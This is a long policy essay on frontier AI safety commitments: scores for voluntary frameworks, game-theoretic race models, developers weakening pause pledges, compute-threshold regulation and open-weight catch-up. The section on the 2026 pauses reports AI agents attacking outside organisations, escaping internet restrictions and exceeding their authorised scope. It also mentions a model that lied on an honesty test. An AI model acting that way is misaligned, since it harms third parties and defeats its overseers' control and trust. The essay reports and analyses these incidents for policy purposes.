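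Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, received no score because they had not published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

These numbers are much lower than the White House scores, but the two studies measured different things. A company could get a White House point with one adequate public statement, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared each company's framework with an ideal drawn from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. They also read only the frameworks. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, partly because it described possible threats more explicitly, but other rating groups that look at wider evidence put Google DeepMind well ahead. Anthropic's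 score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

The study's most useful figure is probably 54%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling. They calculated it by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and company A scored 80% and 0% while company B scored 0% and 60%. Their overall scores would be 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better text on each criterion would score 70%.

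A developer could score three times the median by adopting wording that its competitors have already published. That makes it difficult for a company to argue that such commitments are impractical for the industry. But the result doesn't show that one company has the resources to carry them all out, or that doing so would make it safe. Even the imaginary company misses 46% of the benchmark. Its 54% may also be slightly too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores each time tends to select scoring mistakes made in a company's favour.

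The ceiling varies widely by area. In governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, it is 75%, while the median is only 20%. Developers can copy banking's use of chief risk officers and internal audit departments, but most haven't. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. Developers have less to copy here because nobody has long experience of estimating how likely a model is to help someone cause mass casualties. Pressure on developers could improve governance fairly quickly, but risk analysis also needs research.

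These findings concern what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document that reports a model's test results and limitations), despite a commitment to share such results. They also acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices would get a low score if its document were thin. A good framework gives an inspector something to check, but someone still has to check whether the company follows it.

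### Evidence from other fields

Evidence from outside AI suggests that the text of a code does little on its own. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a test of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had joined a company as lead developer, then decided what to do in 11 difficult situations based mostly on real cases. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They showed the other half the ACM code and told them that the culture rested on it.

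The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In a case resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to build software that evades a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment was fairly small, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The comparison group had also heard that their employer valued ethics, which might have narrowed the difference. Some earlier experiments in other professions did find fewer unethical decisions where there was a code. But in the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than the code. Nineteen of the students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to build the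 cheating software. Perhaps a memorable case teaches people more than a list of duties does, though students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

Nobody in that experiment faced a penalty. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found simply having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

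American chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow shared codes on pollution and safety. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and if anything they improved more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties at the time, so a company could enjoy the reputation of membership without following the codes. These companies had money at stake, so their position was closer to that of AI developers than the position of people answering a questionnaire is. The researchers could also measure the companies' emissions, but there is no equivalent public record of AI developers'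 security failures or near misses.

A code can gain stronger controls after it is adopted. In 2010 private security companies, which supply armed guards in places such as war zones, agreed on an international code of conduct with governments and human-rights groups. It began with 58 signatories and had 659 by June 2013. That September its supporters launched an association in Geneva to certify companies against the code, monitor how they behave and help deal with complaints. The United Nations then required companies that wanted to guard its agencies to be members, so a company outside the association could lose contracts.

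By October 2022 the association had 113 companies as members or affiliates, far fewer than had signed the original code. The industry changed in those nine years, so the oversight may not explain the whole drop, but many companies were probably more willing to sign a promise than to let someone check whether they kept it. The case also shows that a voluntary code can gain real consequences without a new treaty if a large customer insists on it, though it doesn't show how much the guards' conduct improved.

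### The case for codes

Supporters of voluntary codes can accept most of this evidence and still defend the codes. They usually argue that codes let companies try out methods before they become compulsory, that codes create a public standard, and that some eventually become law.

People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the commitments a good first step. They valued the usual speed and flexibility of soft law, and also the chance for policymakers to see prototypes of possible rules. Later events give this view some support. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* records that four of the companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement. The forum has since published technical guidance on safety frameworks, and twelve companies have now written frameworks varied enough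 for outsiders to compare. But a trial is useful only if someone learns the results, and a policymaker who wanted to know which way of protecting weights worked best would have found very little information.

The argument about a public standard is stronger. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because the companies had accepted a published text. The researchers could also use that text to dispute what companies said about themselves. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it, and its competitors could easily do the same. Embarrassment over low scores may push some companies to improve, though neither study tracked whether it did. A vague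 standard weakens this pressure because a company can say it understood the words differently.

Some promises have become law, at least in part. In Seoul, companies volunteered to publish safety frameworks. Now the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to supply one to the authorities, and SB-53 requires large frontier developers in California to publish one. Mittelstadt worried in 2019 that self-regulation would give policymakers a reason not to legislate. Europe and California legislated anyway, though self-regulation may have delayed them, and Congress has passed no comparable national law.

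A law that holds companies to their own promises also depends on how those promises are worded. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB-53, and that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. A developer that writes "we will pause training" could be fined for continuing, but probably not if it had written "we may consider pausing".

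## Why developers and states weaken their own promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework promised that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic then replaced that promise with several narrower ones, most of which depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks already took competitors into account. All three companies give much the same reason, that one company's precautions achieve little if its rivals are careless. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why that reasoning is so hard to escape.

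### The temptation to cut safety

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to take care with their next model or cut safety work to save time. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer that receives them.

| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

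A does better by cutting whether B takes care (5 rather than 3) or cuts too (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both took care. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't help, because each still does better by breaking its promise.

Developers may keep taking care if they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they face it with every new generation of models, and each takes care until the other cuts, then cuts in every later round. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the current one. Taking care forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Cutting now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Taking care is worth at least as much as cutting when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

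The weight *w* reflects how patient a developer is and how likely it thinks another round is. A company has a low *w* if it is running out of money or expects the race to end soon.

If cutting safety could win a decisive lead, worth 20 instead of 5, the weight must be at least (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 17/19, or about 0.89. If *w* is the chance of another round, a weight of 0.5 means that the developers expect two rounds in all, while 17/19 means nine and a half. Two companies could therefore keep their promises for years while their models were ordinary products, then break them when one model looked likely to give its developer a decisive lead, even if neither company had become less patient or less honest.

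Even 0.89 is optimistic, because it depends on the loser being able to retaliate in the next round. If the winner kept earning 5 a round instead, no weight below 1 would be enough. Secrecy also raises the required weight, which in the original game would go from 0.5 to about 0.71 if B took two rounds to notice that A was cutting.

The model omits customers, courts and governments, all of which can make cutting less attractive. It has only two developers, each either careful or not, and it counts only their gains, leaving out harm to everyone else. It also treats mutual cutting as a mildly disappointing result. A developer that expected mutual cutting to end in disaster for itself would rather be careful alone, unless it thought its rival's carelessness would cause the disaster anyway. A high enough weight on the future makes lasting care possible but does not guarantee it, because two developers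 that each expect the other to cut will both cut, however patient they are.

### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a single race between several teams to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. Teams may also have some enmity, meaning they dislike the idea of a rival winning. At full enmity, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

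More teams and more enmity can both make disaster more likely, as one would expect. The surprising result is that information can too.

Suppose two teams at full enmity have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader is secure only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.5, for example, it would lose to a follower that chose any level below 0.3. It therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. The race is safer with public capabilities only when the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time.

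This is an argument against only one kind of transparency, the disclosure of capabilities. Knowing how capable a rival is can intensify a race. Developers also need to know how careful their rivals are, so that they can retaliate against carelessness and thereby sustain care in the repeated game. They currently publish more about capabilities than about safety, as the scores for the White House commitments showed. They couldn't keep capabilities secret for long anyway, since customers can compare the products. A disclosure rule could still require them to publish at least as much about their safety work as about their test scores.

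In a third model, voluntary promises do well if developers are punished for breaking them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han and colleagues simulated developers that copy whichever strategies earn the most. Punishing every developer that took risks could hold back useful work where the risks were small. Letting developers choose whether to promise safe conduct, and punishing only those that broke their promise, worked better. This arrangement gave good results for society in every short race the researchers considered, whether the punishment came from other developers or from an institution.

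Most real pledges lack the punishment. They also have a weakness that the model does not cover. A developer can rewrite its own promise instead of breaking it, so nobody can accuse it of a breach.

### What happened to the pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C or a C+ (the index's table and text differ), and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

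The institute isn't neutral. It convened the Asilomar conference and has campaigned on AI risk ever since. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of its reviewers share its worries. A few of the indicators come close to measuring agreement with the institute, such as whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so the grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The finding about pause pledges is easier to verify, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

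Anthropic made the clearest pledge in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs, with stricter security and safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay release whenever it could not keep up with those requirements. It added in a footnote that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so.

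Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's policy had an exception from the start. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider, so that it applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the American government to regulate. Few people noticed the change, and at the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

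Anthropic also made smaller changes, which are listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and it began applying the standard that same month. Both changes had plausible technical reasons, but they also made the policy easier to comply with.

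Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the general pledge. In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
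- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In models of racing, developers cut safety the most in this situation, and it is probably the one Anthropic is most likely to face. Both promises also depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic expects to often lack. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if others were lax, but now starts with looser ones that it tightens if others are strict or if it is clearly ahead.

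Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It added a public list of safety goals and a regular report on the overall risk from its models, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other situations. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes a little further and says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in those situations. But SaferAI still marks down this kind of wording when it scores frameworks.

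### The reasons the companies give

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition, including the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

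Anthropic had also hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly. The company doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone, and cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, called security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

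Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw another fault in the old policy. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that admitted crossing a threshold might have to slow down while its rivals did not. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to the pressure. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its next threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest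 model anyway, and outsiders can't tell whether it removed the threshold because the threshold was badly designed or because complying with it was about to become burdensome.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release would raise the level of risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has occurred, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge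 the change. It must also remain more protective than the competitor.

Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or further development, or take additional precautions. In February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer uses them. This clause is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards or to remain more careful than the least careful company.

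Competition can also lead a developer to weaken a promise without changing its wording. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, reports that xAI said in August 2025 it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity but did not clearly provide the safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. Two outside analysts disagreed, but nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

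### Whether one company should pause alone

In its defence, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

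The argument is reasonable, but it depends on two assumptions that are hard to check: that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers safer, or at least doesn't speed them up, and that a pause by Anthropic would influence no one. Williams and Freund doubt the second. They think a real pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to solve the problem that Anthropic complains about. A report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

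They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think it is better to admit that than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. An unused escape clause also gives a company a reason to claim that its model adds little to the risk. Karnofsky similarly says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The text did allow this, but Anthropic did little to correct people who had taken the pledge as binding. In 2023 the company itself had said that its system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety procedures fell behind.

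Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. When promises are conditional, companies can weaken their safeguards in response to one another without breaking their word. Imagine three developers whose safeguards score 9, 8 and 4 out of 10. The second company's policy requires it only to stay above its weakest competitor, so it drops to 5. The first has promised to be strict only if all its competitors are, so it drops to 6. The third now has less reason to improve. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made the same complaint about all the developers' frameworks, and said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined them all.

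Conditional promises aren't bad in themselves, however. The strategy that sustains care in the repeated game is a conditional promise, and companies can tighten such promises together as well as loosen them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies later built filters against biological weapons, similar to its own. A lot depends on what a company must do when it cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Uncertainty protects the public if the stricter rule applies until the company proves that a rival has been careless, but helps the company carry on if the looser rule applies until it proves that its rivals are careful.

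Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on what others did. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Neither would make the company fall behind its competitors.

### States in the same position

Governments have a similar problem. A government that restricts its developers may fear losing an economic or military lead to one that does not, and it could gain more from a decisive lead than any company could. Anthropic observes that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety has gained little traction in the US federal government. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement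 for safety frameworks or independent checks.

Companies and states can each use the other's inaction to justify their own. Anthropic gave the lack of regulation as one reason for loosening its pledge, while a government worried about foreign rivals has a reason not to regulate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call came with heavy conditions. Several well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical terms that each could verify. Nobody offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

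States do sometimes stop a model. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the American Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, using an export-control directive and citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Such an order may be easier for a state in a race than slowing its developers, because keeping a powerful model from foreign rivals protects the state's lead.

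### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work that summer, without waiting for anyone to agree. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into other organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

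OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. The company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

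Both companies stopped even though they had already loosened their written pledges, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race models. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its new safeguards, not when its competitors had also stopped. The Future of Life Institute's index does not reflect any of this because its evidence ended in June.

It is less clear how much developers lost by pausing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended, so the summer pause may not have delayed it much. The September decisions seem to have been a bigger loss, because they removed a planned product from the release schedule.

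The incidents had also reduced what the companies stood to gain by carrying on, so the game's payoff of 5 for cutting safety had shrunk. An agent that attacks outsiders can bring lawsuits and investigations, and few customers want to buy one that ignores its instructions. Pausing may therefore have been in the companies' commercial interest as well as the right thing to do. The incentive to pause would be weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on strangers, perhaps years later, and might never be traced to the model.

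The old pledges were also meant to take effect earlier. Anthropic's original policy called for a pause when safeguards fell behind a model's abilities, before the model had harmed anyone, whereas the pauses of 2026 followed break-ins and escapes. A company can learn from a small accident this way, but pausing afterwards is too late if the harm is irreversible.

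## How thresholds and access limits lose force as AI becomes cheaper

A law can stop a developer from rewriting its own promise, but it must define which models it covers. The European Union and California both do this mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers. Limits on who may use a finished model also weaken, because other developers soon build comparable models and some publish them.

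### Why lawmakers count computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for basing thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, which can usually do more harm. Developers can estimate how much computation they will use before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without learning any trade secrets. Evading a threshold is difficult because training with less computation generally produces a worse model. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies.

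An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would need a full year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training would take longer in practice because chips rarely sustain that speed.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to work as a filter. When a model crosses it, the regulator should be alerted and the developer should have to test the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs, because the amount of computation is only a crude guide to danger.

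The EU's AI Act roughly follows this plan. Once a model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

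The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB-53, 2025) sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold must publish a basic report when releasing it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly report to the Office on risks from models they use internally.

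Only the legislature can change California's threshold. Earlier drafts of the law gave that power to the Attorney General, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version only lets the state's Department of Technology recommend new definitions. The department starts making recommendations in 2027, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

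### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP because that is how much computation it currently takes to train a model with some dangerous ability. If better methods divide this amount, *C*, by *g* every year, a developer needs *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time for a tenfold fall |
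|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.3 years |

If *g* is 3, after three years developers can reach the dangerous ability with 1/27 of the threshold computation. If *g* is 6, they need only 1/216. The year of work that once took 1,000 chips would take a single chip after about six years if *g* is 3, or about four if *g* is 6. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that rules based on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, since no regulator can watch every such chip.

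Nobody knows *g* precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a central estimate of 3, so a model that needed 10,000 high-end chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* lists estimates from 3 to 60. If *g* were 60, the computation needed would fall from 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in three years, an amount one A100 could perform in under two days. That rate probably couldn't last three years, but even one year of it would leave the threshold 60 times too high.

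The estimates vary partly because researchers have few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation, and also measured how much capability rose each year for the same amount of computation. That yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 of the study's capability units, with a median of about 0.4.

There may be no single value of *g*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the move from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, small developers have gained less from better methods than the usual estimates suggest, and the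 formula exaggerates how quickly dangerous abilities reach them. But *g* could also rise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* points out that AI systems might take over the search for better algorithms relatively early, because it is intellectual work.

Some models more capable than GPT-4 already fall below legal thresholds for training computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126, and Epoch estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure Epoch labels speculative, which is below California's threshold. Computation can also overstate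 ability. xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as Kimi K2.5, although it may have taken almost 90 times as much computation to train.

The EU's threshold also covers more models than lawmakers may have intended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so more developers are passing 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. A fixed threshold can therefore include models that are not at the frontier while still missing some dangerous ones.

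### Computation spent after training

A developer or user can also make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or try a problem many times, before it answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating models by their training. He estimates that each tenfold increase in inference computation, the computation used to run a trained model, improves performance about as much as a roughly fivefold increase in training computation.

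By that rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference computation performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 4 × 0.7), or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above both the EU's and California's thresholds, although the original model is well below them. A user could reserve the extra computation for the few questions that mattered most.

Ord's main reservation is that, with many methods, adding computation eventually stops improving results. Extra reasoning also helps more with long problems and easily checked answers than with problems that rely on intuition. But developers have been raising these limits quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after the main training run could be worth up to 20 times more training computation,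 and thought they were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Ord's example is equivalent to about 600 times more.

Adding inference computation to the threshold would not easily fix this. A training threshold applies to a model, but the amount of inference depends on how each customer uses it, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower training threshold for models that have been adapted to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this rule would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

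Developers can also use one model's best answers, produced through long reasoning, as training data for the next. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate such data, while California's definition doesn't mention it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds still work as a first screen but aren't enough on their own. It proposes studying controls that apply while a model is running, including ways to monitor a system, verify what it has been doing, and enforce limits on it.

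### Who catches up, and when

Cheaper training helps developers with small budgets but does not necessarily help them overtake the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more people afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which gives everyone more performance for the same money. The access effect can be large. For example, the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

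Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million. Better algorithms divide the cost of training by 3 each year and better chips divide it by a further 1.3, so the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. The follower reaches the leader's original performance after about 20 months. By then the leader can buy ten times as much effective training for its $1 billion, and still has the better model.

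Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at the few developers with the largest budgets, so it is worth supervising them closely. But their lead doesn't prevent others from gaining the same abilities later. Pilz and colleagues consider the time before others catch up critical for evaluating the danger and preparing for it. The leaders may even lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a natural ceiling. For example, software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered.

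The interval is much shorter than 20 months when a capable follower publishes its model's weights, because other people can then use the model without paying to train it. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones in general capability. When Epoch measured the gap again in May 2026, the average since January was four months.

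Several evaluators have separately measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of a closed model from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* entry of 16 October, the latest result, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

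These figures suggest roughly how long a restriction can delay attackers. If a developer lets only vetted security firms use a model that is unusually good at hacking, attackers may be able to download a comparable one about half a year later. They could get that ability sooner by stealing the model, or later if the model is a bigger advance than usual. AISI notes that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and that it can't predict from the past lag how soon open models will match them. AISI also tested only cyber ability, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

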